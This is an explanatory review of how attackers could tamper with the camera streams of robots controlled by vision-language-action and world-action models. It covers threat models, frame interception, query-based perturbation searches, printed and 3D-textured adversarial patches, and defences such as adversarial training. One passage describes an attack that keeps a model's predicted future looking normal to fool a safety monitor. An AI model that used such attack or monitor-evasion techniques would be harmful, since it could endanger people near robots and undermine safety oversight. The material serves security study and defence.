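# Who can tamper with a robot's sensor stream: attacker access to robots run by foundation models

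## How a camera image becomes a robot movement, and where it can be changed

A robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that helps control a robot by interpreting its observations, planning its actions or producing them. It depends on the robot's sensor stream, the camera images and other readings, such as joint angles, that it receives while the robot works. Someone who alters that stream can change what the robot does without touching a motor or issuing a command. Security researchers have repeatedly made such models fail this way. Each of their papers has a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. The results apply to working robots only where a real attacker could get the access that the threat model assumes.

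### The models and the control loop

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into commands, such as a small movement of the gripper. Altered images enter through the encoder, which developers usually take from a model trained on pictures and text from the internet and change little or not at all. An attacker may therefore be able to download much the same encoder.

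A world-action model (WAM) couples the choice of actions with a prediction of what will happen next. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines VLAs and WAMs as functions of the same inputs, past observations and an instruction. A VLA returns the next several actions, while a WAM also returns the observations it predicts for the same stretch of time. The WAM either computes the two jointly or predicts the future first and then works out which actions would lead there. The boundary between VLAs and WAMs is loose in practice. Under the definition in *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a WAM need not contain a separate predictive model when it runs.

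Both kinds work inside a control loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a model selects actions, a controller computes motor commands from them, the motors move the body, and new observations show the result (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). Most current models output an action chunk, a short series of movements computed from one observation. The prediction horizon is the number of actions in the chunk, and the execution horizon is the number that the robot carries out before the model computes new ones. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains that a short execution horizon lets the robot respond sooner to new images but requires more computation and more transitions between separately computed chunks.

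### The path of one image

When a robot arm is told to pick up a cup, the camera's sensor converts light from the cup into pixel values. These travel over a cable to the robot's computer, often through USB or MIPI CSI, a standard link between camera modules and small computers. A driver, the program that operates the camera, assembles the values into a frame and passes it to other software. Many robots use ROS 2, software in which programs exchange messages on named topics. On these robots, a camera program publishes the frame on a topic, and every program subscribed to that topic receives a copy. ROS 2 commonly sends these messages using DDS, a messaging standard. Another program then crops and resizes the frame and passes it to the model with the instruction and the joint readings.

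The model may run on the robot, or the frame may have to cross a network to reach it. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a design in which a client program on the robot streams observations to a policy server, which returns actions and can run on a different machine. The client queues the returned chunk of actions and keeps the robot moving while the server computes the next one. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a simpler default, in which the company's robot-learning software calls the model once per control tick and waits for the output.

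Finally, the motor controller takes each action from the chunk and drives the joints towards it. It compares the commanded position with the measured one and corrects the difference. This makes the arm follow the command more exactly, even when the command came from a false image. Limits on speed or force may still stop a dangerous command.

An alteration made early on this path must still work after every later step. A printed pattern on the table reaches the model through changing light, a changing viewing angle, the lens and the crop. An attacker who replaces the frame just before the model receives it can set every pixel exactly. Many published attacks alter the image at that late point, so their results are weak evidence of what a printed pattern could do.

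### Five attack positions

The attack position is the point on the path where the attacker acts. The table divides the path into five positions and lists the people normally found at each. These people could get there without breaking in, though most of them have no wish to attack anything.

| Attack position | What lies there | In a home | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Whatever the cameras look at | Residents, guests, tradespeople, senders of parcels | Pickers, drivers, visitors, suppliers whose labels end up on the shelves |
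| Sensor | The camera, its lens and its cable | The owner, a repairer, a previous owner | Maintenance technicians, staff left alone with a parked robot |
| Robot's computer | Drivers, messaging software, often the model | The owner if the maker allows it, the maker through updates | The firm that installed the robots, the maker, site engineers |
| Local network | Wi-Fi and cables between machines on the site | Anyone with the Wi-Fi password, other household devices | IT staff, contractors, other machines on the same network |
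| Remote service | Vendor's cloud, policy server, fleet manager | Vendor staff, remote operators, holders of the account password | Vendor staff, the cloud host, operators of the fleet manager |

A fleet manager is software that assigns work to many robots and monitors them, so an attacker who controls it can affect a whole site at once. A policy server is remote from the robot but can be in the same building, even in the next room. The sensor position covers two rather different attackers, one who shines light into the lens from a distance and one who opens the casing and attaches hardware to the cable.

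### Where the trust boundaries lie

A trust boundary is a line in a system's design beyond which incoming data may no longer be genuine. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) draws these boundaries for a wheeled or tracked ground robot that works with a nearby "edge" server and a language model in the cloud. It starts from a data-flow diagram, which maps a system's programs, data stores and outside parties, and the data that pass between them. It then applies STRIDE to each place where data cross a boundary. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it happened), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

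Their diagram has two boundaries. One encloses the edge server, where programs process images, write requests to the language model and dispatch commands. The other encloses the robot with its sensors, onboard computer and controller. Outside both lie the operator, the cloud model, external data services, a fixed camera that overlooks the workspace, and the physical surroundings. Data cross at six places:

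- between the operator and the server
- between the server and the cloud model
- from the fixed camera to the server
- between external services and either the server or the cloud model
- between the server and the robot, over a wireless link
- between the robot and its surroundings

An image from the robot's own camera makes two of these crossings, first as light entering the robot and then as data sent from it to the server. An image from the fixed camera makes one. Nagaraja and colleagues regard the fixed camera as an unverified source because it delivers frames without authentication or signed timestamps, so a rogue video source could replace it.

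The camera cable inside the robot crosses no boundary, but an attacker with sustained physical access could fit a device between the camera module and the computer and alter frames there. Later software checks would treat the altered frames as genuine. Nagaraja and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Liu and colleagues injected light strips into a camera's data lane on a small deep-learning device. This showed that the method works on comparable hardware, though Liu and colleagues did not attack a working robot.

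The diagram needs some adjustment for a robot that runs a VLA, because a VLA produces movements directly from the image. In the system that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, software turns images into a description of the scene, and a language model plans from that description. The boundaries also depend on where the model runs. They observe that putting the model on the robot removes the network threats to the channel between robot and model, and concentrates the processing on one small computer. Their analysis assumes that no attacker begins with privileged control of a machine, so it excludes anyone who already has root access (full administrative control) on the robot's computer. They did the analysis on paper and leave a test on a physical robot to future work.

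### Knowledge, position and access

Papers often use a single label, such as "black-box attack", for three separate questions: what the attacker knows about the model, where the attacker can act, and whether acting there lets the attacker see the sensor stream, change it, or order the robot to move.

White-box knowledge means that the attacker has all of the model's internals, including the numerical weights that training produced. Anyone can get this knowledge of OpenVLA, the model that most VLA attack studies use, by downloading it. Grey-box knowledge means knowing only some of the internals, such as which public encoder a vendor built on. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the internals but may still send the model inputs and observe its outputs. With any of these levels of knowledge, an attacker may compute an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input, often small, that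 makes the model err.

Access comes in three kinds. Read access is the ability to see the sensor stream. An eavesdropper on the fixed camera in the analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues would learn the layout of a facility and who is present, but would not change how the robot moves. For a household, this loss of privacy may be the worst harm an attacker could cause.

Write access is the ability to change the stream. In *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026), for example, the attacker intercepts the current camera image on its way to a WAM, queries the model with altered versions, and delivers one in which no pixel value has changed by more than a small fixed amount. The attacker cannot change the instruction, alter the controller or command the robot. Li and colleagues call this black-box access, which correctly describes the attacker's knowledge, but the attacker's position is strong. An attacker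 on the robot's computer, on the network between robot and model, or at the server must be able to read each frame, try out alternatives on the model and substitute the result before the robot needs its next chunk. A moving robot may not be able to wait for that search to finish, as a simulator can.

Command access is the ability to order the robot to move. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attacker who modifies movement commands on the wireless link between server and robot, or records a valid command and replays it when it is no longer safe. This attacker does not change any image and gains nothing from knowing the model. An attacker with command access rarely has a reason to compute a perturbation, except perhaps to make the resulting accident look like the model's mistake.

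The kind of access an attacker gets depends on how each data flow is protected, not only on the attacker's position. That same wireless link carries commands one way and camera data the other. An attacker on it can read any unencrypted traffic, and can send images or commands to any program that accepts messages without checking the sender. Designers can protect each flow separately, as SROS 2 allows for ROS 2 messages, so a robot may well encrypt its video and leave its commands open, or the reverse.

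### Altered images in a loop

An attacker who alters one camera image can influence a robot beyond that image. In a control loop, a wrong output moves the arm, and perhaps an object such as a cup, so the next image shows a scene partly changed by the error. An image classifier doesn't have this feedback. It may mislabel an altered photograph, but the next photograph is unaffected.

Chunking, where the model computes several actions from one image, adds to this. OpenVLA-OFT, a chunking version of OpenVLA, computes eight actions at a time for a robot that performs twenty per second, so one image determines 0.4 seconds of movement. The safety survey by Li and colleagues calls this interval a visual blind spot because the robot acts without a new observation.

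In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot can still finish its task after an attack on its camera images ends. In simulation, they pasted a computed patch onto the images that OpenVLA-OFT received, then removed it and let the model continue with clean images for the steps that remained. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long manipulation tasks, the robot finished 77.9% of episodes when the patch was removed at the point where it had first clearly disturbed the actions. The success rate fell to 70.7% when the patch stayed for one more chunk, 64.9% for two more, and 36.2% for five more (two seconds).

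Wu and colleagues ran controls to test whether any disturbance of that length would have the same effect. At the five-chunk mark, the robot recovered in 95.7% of episodes after a patch of random pixels. It recovered in 89.9% when they instead added random errors to its actions, each as large as those the attack had caused, and in 87.0% when all the errors in an episode pointed in one direction. The computed attack leads the robot into worse situations than equally large errors do, but the experiments did not identify why. No object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of steps.

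The study did not isolate the effect of a single altered image, since the patch stayed in view until it was removed. The result for the earliest removal is still the nearest guide to a brief attack, and it is fairly reassuring because restoring clean images was enough in more than three quarters of episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, a second set of tasks, the share was 96.8%, but it fell to 39.3% after five more chunks.

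The robot can recover because each clean image shows where the arm and the cup actually are, and the model can plan from there. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) gives an example with an ordinary error instead of an attack. A simulated robot missed its grasp on a bowl. When it ran a chunk of 64 actions without a new image, it carried on as though it held the bowl, and the deviation grew. When a checking program compared fresh images with the plan, discarded the rest of the chunk and called the model again, the robot tried the grasp a second time and completed the task.

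Clean images can also limit the harm done by an attacker who reaches only some of the frames. *ARB4WM* (2026) benchmarks attacks on simulated agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings. On a scale where 1 is full performance, one agent averaged 0.58 across five white-box attacks and a random-noise baseline when every frame was altered, 0.77 when every second frame was, and 0.94 when every fourth was. The last figure is close to its score under random noise alone. These agents carry a running memory from frame to frame, which an attack can corrupt and later clean frames can partly correct. Many VLAs work from the current image or a short history, as Lu and colleagues note. They have less memory to corrupt, so more of the lasting harm would come from where the arm and the objects have ended up.

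## Experiments that edit the image before the model receives it

*BadWAM* (Li et al., July 2026) specifies exactly how much an attacker may alter camera frames before they reach a world-action model (WAM). Li and colleagues also measured how many queries the attack needs and how long it takes, which helps show whether anyone could carry it out on a moving robot.

### The attacker in BadWAM

Before each new action chunk, the attacker adds a change δₜ to the current image oₜ and delivers the result:

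õₜ = clip(oₜ + δₜ), with ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε

The clip function keeps every pixel value within the range of a valid image, and the condition after it limits the change in each value to ε. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, so the altered image looks much like the original. They apply the change after software has resized the camera views and joined them into the single picture that the model receives. An attacker who intervened earlier, nearer the camera, would have to find a change that survives the resizing and joining.

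The study covers two levels of black-box access. At the first, the attacker sees only the action chunk that the model returns for each image. At the second, the attacker also sees the future that the WAM predicts, as video frames or internal features. Some researchers propose using a monitoring program to check that prediction and stop the robot if the predicted outcome looks unsafe. An attacker who can see the prediction can try to keep it looking normal.

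Without the model's weights, the attacker cannot calculate which pixel changes would disturb the actions most and has to find them by trial and error. The attacker picks a random pattern of small increases and decreases across the whole image, sends the model one version with the pattern added and one with it subtracted, and measures how far each resulting action chunk departs from the chunk for the clean image. The attacker then moves the perturbation a step towards the more disruptive version and trims any value that exceeds ε. Eight rounds take 16 queries and the clean image takes one more, for a total of 17 queries per decision. The attacker does not need to know the task or whether the robot is failing at it.

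At the second level of access, the search can maximise a different score, D_act − λD_img. D_act is the distance between the clean and altered action chunks, D_img is the distance between the two predicted futures, and λ sets the weight of D_img. A high score means the actions change a lot while the predicted future stays close to the clean one.

### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues ran the attack on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 manipulation tasks, and on RoboTwin, which has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They tested three WAMs, with 20 trials per task. One returns only actions when it runs, another predicts actions and future images jointly, and the third predicts the future first and derives the actions from it. On LIBERO, the success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1% for the action-only model, from 98.1% to 61.5% for the joint model, and from 98.4% to 66.1%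 for the future-first model. The damage varied by task, and on 17 of the 40 tasks the action-only model succeeded in no more than a quarter of the trials under attack.

The three models lost between 7.3 and 17.5 percentage points on RoboTwin. The action-only model's 53.4-point loss on LIBERO is therefore the largest of the six results and is not typical.

Random noise accounts for much of the damage on LIBERO. When Li and colleagues replaced the 17-query search with random changes within the same limit, success fell to 71.0% for the joint model and 75.2% for the future-first model. These drops are nearly three quarters as large as those the search caused. An attacker who can write to the image but cannot query the model would cause a drop only nine or ten percentage points smaller on these two models.

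The version of the attack designed to preserve the predicted future did almost as much harm, with success rates of 63.0% and 67.0%, but preserved the prediction only slightly better. At similar attack strength, the average distance between the clean and altered predictions fell from 14.01 to 13.04, or about 7%. The distance was smaller on 39 of the 40 tasks, but the experiments did not include a monitor that had to accept or reject a prediction.

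Li and colleagues did not test the attack on a physical robot because it searches for harmful movements whose consequences nobody can limit in advance. They also do not claim that the perturbations would work as physical patterns, such as printed patches in front of the camera.

### FreezeVLA and ADVLA

Two earlier studies of vision-language-action models (VLAs) put the attacker in the same position but assume more knowledge of the model.

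In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model but does not know the user's instruction. The attacker wants to make the robot stop and ignore further commands. Some VLAs have a special output that ends a series of movements, and others have one that means "do nothing". The attacker alters the image so that the model produces this output whatever the user asks for. To do this, the attacker starts with varied instructions written by a language model, replaces words with synonyms that make the robot harder to freeze, and adjusts the image until it works against those wordings too.

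Altered images, with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255, froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of tests. The rate was 73.3% for SpatialVLA, a model with added information about positions in three dimensions, and 59.8% for π₀, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, for an average of 76.2% across the three. The tests used scenes from LIBERO and instructions that the method had not trained against. An ordinary attack tuned to one instruction averaged only 13.2%. Tuning the image to many varied instructions, without the synonym search, reached 70.9%, so most of the improvement came from varying the instructions.

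Freezing the robot suits an attacker who cannot recompute the perturbation often. Wang and colleagues note that a wrong movement changes the camera's view, which can quickly make a perturbation useless, while a frozen robot keeps the same view. An attacker who controls the image path could stop many robots more simply by withholding images. A perturbation is harder to notice than missing images, since a frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task.

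*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) assumes a grey-box attacker who has the weights of the visual encoder and the projection layer, but not those of the language model or the action decoder. The projection layer converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. The attack maximises 1 − cos(F, F_clean), where F and F_clean are the projected features of the altered and clean images. This makes the two sets of features as dissimilar as possible without requiring the attacker to compute an action.

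They attacked four versions of OpenVLA, each trained on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with 500 trials per group. With clean images, the robot failed in 23.5% of trials on average. With changes of at most 4/255, it failed in 90.7% after four rounds of computation and in 100% after six. With random noise of the same size, it failed in only about 25%. Even at 8/255, roughly the limit in BadWAM, noise had almost no effect on OpenVLA, so not every robot foundation model is as sensitive to noise as the WAMs that Li and colleagues tested.

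Zhang and colleagues argue that the grey-box assumption makes their attack more realistic. It requires less than full knowledge of the model, but an attacker who has only identified a vendor's public encoder would still lack the projection layer, which developers train as part of their own VLA. A vendor can keep this layer private, although OpenVLA's is public because the whole model is.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Largest change per pixel value | Models | Main result on LIBERO |
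|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, BadWAM | Black-box, with 17 queries per decision | About 8/255 | Three WAMs | Task success fell from 96.5% to 43.1% for one model |
| Wang and colleagues, FreezeVLA | White-box, but instruction unknown | 4/255 | SpatialVLA, OpenVLA, π₀ | The model froze in 76.2% of tests on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, ADVLA | Grey-box: encoder and projection layer | 4/255 | Four versions of OpenVLA | Task failure rose from 23.5% to 100% |

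BadWAM and ADVLA measure whether the robot finishes its task, while FreezeVLA measures whether the model gives the inactive output, so readers cannot rank the attacks by strength from the percentages.

### The time needed for 17 queries

On a moving robot, BadWAM's search has to finish before the next action chunk is due. The time it takes is the number of queries multiplied by the model's response time:

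17 queries × 0.1 seconds = 1.7 seconds

The 0.1 seconds is assumed, because Li and colleagues do not report a response time for a single query. The time available depends on the robot's execution horizon. Li and colleagues' models output chunks of 32 actions, which last 1.6 seconds if we assume the OpenVLA-OFT robot's rate of 20 actions per second. That robot's own chunks of eight actions last 0.4 seconds.

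| Response time per query | Time for 17 queries | Robot that carries out 8 actions (0.4 s) | Robot that carries out 32 actions (1.6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s (assumed) | 0.34 s | In time | In time |
| 0.1 s (assumed) | 1.7 s | About 4 times too slow | Slightly too slow |
| 0.84 s (estimated from the prototype) | 14.3 s | About 36 times too slow | About 9 times too slow |

The estimate in the last row comes from a test in which Li and colleagues varied the number of perturbation queries in the search. Going from 1 to 32 queries increased the joint model's search time from 2.59 to 28.68 seconds, or by about 0.84 seconds per extra query. They warn that these times include collecting extensive statistics, so an attacker's version could be much faster. To meet the two deadlines, the model would have to answer each query in less than about 0.024 or 0.094 seconds, and then still process the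 final image.

An attack that misses the deadline can still work. If the robot's software waits for the model, as LeRobot's does by default, the robot pauses before each chunk of actions and then carries out the harmful actions, though someone nearby might notice the pauses. A robot that keeps moving during the search would receive actions computed for a scene that has since changed.

With enough hardware, the attacker can also shorten the search by running the two queries in each round at the same time. That leaves eight steps in sequence, which take 0.8 seconds at the assumed speed. Using fewer queries also saves time and weakens the attack only slightly. The joint model's success rate was 67.8% with one perturbation query and 60.3% with 32.

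An attacker with a surrogate model could search for perturbations on faster hardware without querying the robot. When Li and colleagues computed perturbations on one WAM and applied them to another, the attack was only 2.0 to 4.7 points weaker than one computed on the target itself. But their three models build on the same pretrained video model, so this is weak evidence that the attack would transfer to a vendor's unrelated model.

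An attacker who has the model's weights can do most of the computation in advance. In a white-box comparison, Li and colleagues computed one perturbation at the start of each episode, using 16 gradient steps, and then ran the episode as usual. The success rate fell to 49.2% for the joint model and 52.8% for the future-first model, well below the rates under the repeated black-box search.

ADVLA computes a new perturbation for every image. Each round of computation takes about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor, so six rounds take 0.36 seconds. That would just fit within the 0.4-second interval, but the version of OpenVLA that Zhang and colleagues attacked needs a new image for every action, which would leave less time. They compare ADVLA with UADA, an older attack that takes about 15 hours on the same processor to produce one conspicuous patch. UADA may be more practical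 for an attacker who can already edit the images, because the finished patch works on a whole group of tasks without further computation.

The time limit therefore seriously hinders a black-box search against a fast robot, but it matters much less to an attacker who has the weights or who only adds noise to a model that handles noise poorly.

### Who could hold this position

Li and colleagues mention that an attacker could make queries through the interface of a deployed model or the robot's own software, but they do not explain how the attacker would gain access to either.

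A malicious program on the robot's computer could query the model and replace frames if it had enough privileges to intercept data between the camera driver and the model. With those privileges, though, whoever installed it might also be able to command the robot directly. If the model runs on another machine, an attacker could also query it and replace frames over an unprotected network connection.

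A third possibility is a device on the camera cable that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes such a device, citing *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022). In that experiment, at the University of Exeter, the researchers altered images between a USB camera and an object detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture.

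The attack used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed to work on many different images. The attacker can prepare it in advance, so the device does not have to query the model for each frame. This suits a device on the cable, which receives the images but not the robot's actions. The attacker does need knowledge of the model, and the survey classes the attack as white-box.

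The physical access required depends on the robot. On a laboratory arm with a webcam on a stand, the cable may be exposed, and a few minutes alone with the robot could be enough. On a home or warehouse robot with built-in cameras, the attacker would usually have to open the casing, which a repairer or technician could do without attracting attention. The attacker would also need different hardware for a MIPI CSI camera than for a USB camera.

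The Exeter experiment shows that an attacker can alter images before the model receives them, but it targeted an object detector. An adversarial pattern for a vision-language-action (VLA) model would have to keep working as the arm moves and the camera's view changes.

### How common the assumption is

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) list 58 attack studies collected by 15 August 2026. They sort the studies by the parts of the robot system that each attack involves, and one study can fall into several categories. Twenty-nine involve sensor readings. This category covers altered pixels, printed patches, light and sound, so the attacker must edit the digital frame in fewer than 29 studies. The list includes FreezeVLA but not BadWAM or ADVLA, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

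Only six of the 58 studies involve the robot's messaging software, network or remote services, through which an attacker might reach the frames. Only one of those six also involves sensor readings. Researchers have studied what altered images do to a robot far more than how an attacker would gain access to the images.

Liu and colleagues recorded how much access the attacker had in each study, but their published coding table has no column for it, so we can't determine these attackers' access from the survey. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of security and privacy in robots that use foundation models, does include such a column. Its table of work on the foundation model itself lists 23 attacks, excluding two entries on misaligned goals. Eleven are white-box, ten are black-box, and two require no access to the model. Of the seven attacks that work through images, three are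 white-box, two are black-box, and two require no access to the model.

Gong and colleagues use labels such as "black-box" to describe what the attacker can see of the component under attack, not where the attacker intervenes. A black-box attacker may therefore be someone who puts up a printed sign or someone who controls every frame.

The coding table by Liu and colleagues states where researchers tested each attack. At least 16 of the 58 entries name a real robot, including eight of the 29 that involve sensor readings. Four of those eight plant a hidden behaviour in the model before deployment. The other four use patches, printed text or physical signals aimed at the sensors. Going by these descriptions, none of the eight intercepts and edits the digital frames of a working robot.

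Liu and colleagues warn against reading such counts as a measure of risk, since the number of papers reflects what researchers choose to study. They note that visual attacks are popular partly because benchmarks for them are fairly easy to build. Attacks on cloud services and robot fleets could matter a great deal in practice even though few papers cover them. The small number of real-robot tests is similarly weak evidence of how often anyone will attempt attacks on hardware.

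### The case for worst-case testing

Developers still have good reason to test a model against an attacker who controls the image directly. They cannot know what a future attacker will have learned, and a model's weights may leak after thousands of robots are in use. Li and colleagues included their white-box comparison as an upper reference point, to show how much stronger the attack becomes with access to the weights. The joint model's success rate under attack was 61.5% with the black-box search and 49.2% with the white-box attack, so a developer who tried only the black-box search would have missed the larger drop.

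Editing frames in a simulator is also cheap and easy to repeat. Researchers can run the same task many times from the same starting position, with and without the attack, and no equipment gets damaged. If a model still works under the most harmful change they can find within a size limit, it will probably also handle less harmful changes within that limit, including some caused by a faulty camera.

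The limit on the size of the change is unrealistic for this attacker, however, because it keeps the altered image looking normal, which matters only if a person or a program checks the frames. Someone who can replace a frame can also make larger changes or send an old recording. When Li and colleagues raised ε to 0.20, about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, the joint and future-first models failed every task. Preventing the attacker from replacing frames would protect a model from changes of any size, whereas training it to resist small changes would not.

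Liu and colleagues recommend that attack studies report the number of queries, the privileges the attacker needs, the effort of any physical installation, and whether the attack depends on the model's weights. They also propose testing in three stages. Researchers would first test the attack in standard simulators, then check whether its effect survives realistic changes to the sensor image, and finally test it on a real robot at low speed and force, inside a safety cage and with an independent emergency stop. BadWAM, FreezeVLA and ADVLA all belong to the first stage.

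## Patches, lights and signals aimed at the robot's cameras

An attacker can change a robot's sensor stream without tampering with its software, either by changing the scene in front of the camera or by disturbing the camera from outside. This attacker lacks the exact control over pixels that digital attacks rely on.

### Computing a patch that survives a change of angle

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked VLAs with adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a small pattern that an attacker computes in advance and places where the camera will see it. It can be as conspicuous as a sticker, whereas BadWAM and similar attacks limit how much each pixel may change. Wang, Han and colleagues used a small, colourful patch both digitally and physically, and cut the success rate by up to 100% on a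 group of simulated tasks. Two of their attacks disrupt the robot's movements, and a third steers the robot along a path the attacker has chosen.

Of the two disruptive attacks, UADA pushes OpenVLA towards action values as far as possible from the correct ones, while UPA targets the three numbers in each action that set the arm's direction of travel (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025, *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*). Both attacks calculate how a change in the patch would alter the final action, so the attacker needs all of the model's weights.

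A patch computed for one image may fail as soon as the camera sees it from another angle. The usual remedy is a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker pastes a draft patch into an image of the scene, then randomly rotates, enlarges, tilts or brightens it, and feeds the result to the model. From the model's output, the attacker calculates how to adjust the patch's colours to make the error worse. After many repetitions with different transformations, the patch works reasonably well across the whole range. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, write the aim for their own patch in roughly this form:

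δ* = argmin over δ in C of E[ L(π(ξ(x′), l)) ]

Here δ is the patch, x′ is the camera image with the patch in it, l is the instruction, π is the model, ξ is one random transformation, and E is the average over all such transformations. C is the set of colours that a printer can reproduce, and L is a score that falls as the attack gets stronger. Yin and Zhang also penalise abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points, which makes the pattern easier to print.

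In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often a flat patch works when conditions change. The type of patch designed by Taowen Wang and colleagues made every task fail in the original simulated view, but the failure rate fell to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the objects. On a real robot arm, flat patches made the task fail in 40.8% to 50.8% of trials, and patches computed with EOT did only a few points better, at 49.8% to 56.6%. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to tune the flat patches as carefully as possible.

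### Patches that need less knowledge

Xu and colleagues designed the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) for an attacker who does not have the whole model. The attacker needs the weights of the image and language encoders, but not the large model that combines their outputs or any knowledge of the robot arm. EDPA changes the image's encoding as much as possible and disrupts its match with the words of the instruction.

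This is a smaller concession than it may seem, because EDPA's "visual encoder" includes the projection layer, which a vendor can keep private, as with ADVLA.

In simulation, an EDPA patch covering about a twentieth of the image made OpenVLA fail every task in all four LIBERO groups. Xu and colleagues ran each group's ten tasks 50 times and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. OpenVLA failed about 25% of the time without a patch and about 47% with a patch of random noise. Two models that also use a camera on the robot's wrist failed less often under attack, with average failure rates of 65% for OpenVLA-OFT and 46% for π₀. Those tests used a separate patch for each camera, because Xu and colleagues could not compute how one physical patch would look from both. A person who sticks a single patch on a table cannot choose separately what each camera sees.

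The computed patches tended to resemble a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders are too sensitive to robot arms, which appear in nearly every training image, so a patch that looks like one distracts the model. This hypothesis would help explain why models trained on more varied camera views did better.

The earlier attacks computed a patch using images from the whole task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) limits the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames. The attack first uses the model's attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most influence its output, to choose where to place the patch. It then computes a pattern that draws attention away from the objects named in the instruction and bends the arm's path as sharply as possible.

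Xiaofei Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each group of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA failed 81.0% of trials on average when the attack used 30 frames, and 58.7% when it used ten. These rates include trials that the robot would have failed without the attack. UADA, limited to the same 30 frames and the same number of rounds of computation, produced a failure rate of about 59%. The new attack also worked on Hume, a VLA with a different design, which failed 82% to 86% of trials when the attack used 30 frames.

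In a test on a real arm running OpenVLA, an 18-centimetre square printed patch was mounted on a rigid stand facing an overhead camera. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. This is good evidence that a printed patch can work in a real room, at least when it faces the camera directly.

The attacker still needs read access to the robot's first camera frames, its first movements and positions, and enough of the model's internals to compute the patch. Someone standing in the room does not automatically have that access. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on an H100 processor, while the longest simulated task would last 26 seconds at 20 actions per second. An attacker who then has to print and mount the patch could realistically use it only on a later run of the same task.

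### Training models to ignore patches

The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs until it responds correctly to them. Xu and colleagues applied it only to OpenVLA's image encoder. They generated new EDPA patches throughout training and trained the encoder to produce the same features with a patch as without one.

After retraining, OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA dropped from 100% to 66%, while its performance on clean images fell by about 1.6 points. A developer who reported only the average would conceal how little the defence did for longer tasks. The failure rate under EDPA fell to 39.4% on LIBERO-Spatial but was still 91.2% on LIBERO-Long. Against UADA, an attack whose patches were not used in the retraining, the model failed 97.4% of LIBERO-Long trials.

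Yin and Zhang test their defence, VLAGuard, against a patch that draws the model's attention away from the gripper and the object to be grasped. The model uses this attention to choose an action. VLAGuard retrains the image encoder to keep attention on the relevant parts of the scene, using the original model as a reference. It adds no computation when the robot runs.

In simulation, this retraining reduced OpenVLA's failure rate under attack from 100% to 25.9%. Across 2,000 trials in real environments, the average success rate under severe patch attacks rose from 23.0% to 67.4%. Yin and Zhang set a demanding test by assuming that the attacker fully knows the model and, where relevant, the defence. But the robot still failed about a third of the time under attack, which would be poor for one that handles glass or hot food.

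### Patterns on the object that the robot handles

A flat patch looks different from every angle, and a person can easily remove it. Tex3D instead puts the pattern over the surface of an object that the robot has to pick up, so part of the pattern stays visible as the object turns or the camera moves.

The simulator used for LIBERO cannot calculate how a change in an object's colour would affect the model's output. Chen and colleagues therefore draw the object in a second program that can, and insert it into the simulator's image of the background. They give more weight in the calculation to the moments that matter most to the task, especially the grasp. They also use EOT to vary the viewpoint, distance, brightness and blur.

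Their highest simulated failure rate, 96.7%, was for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, in a version of the attack that steers the robot towards a wrong target. The figure counts failures at the user's task, whether or not the robot reached the attacker's target. Averaged over all four groups of tasks, with 50 trials per task, this version produced the following failure rates:

| Model | No attack | Tex3D |
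|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| π₀ | 4.6% | 73.3% |
| π₀.₅, a later version of π₀ | 2.8% | 71.2% |

Painting the object a plain colour or covering it with random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate by only a few percentage points, so an unusual appearance alone does not explain the result.

In physical tests, Chen and colleagues 3D-printed objects with the computed patterns and tested them on a Franka Panda, a common laboratory arm, using a single camera. The robot failed its task in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials, with 100 trials per task. That failure rate is well below the peak in simulation but higher than any flat patch achieved in the same tests.

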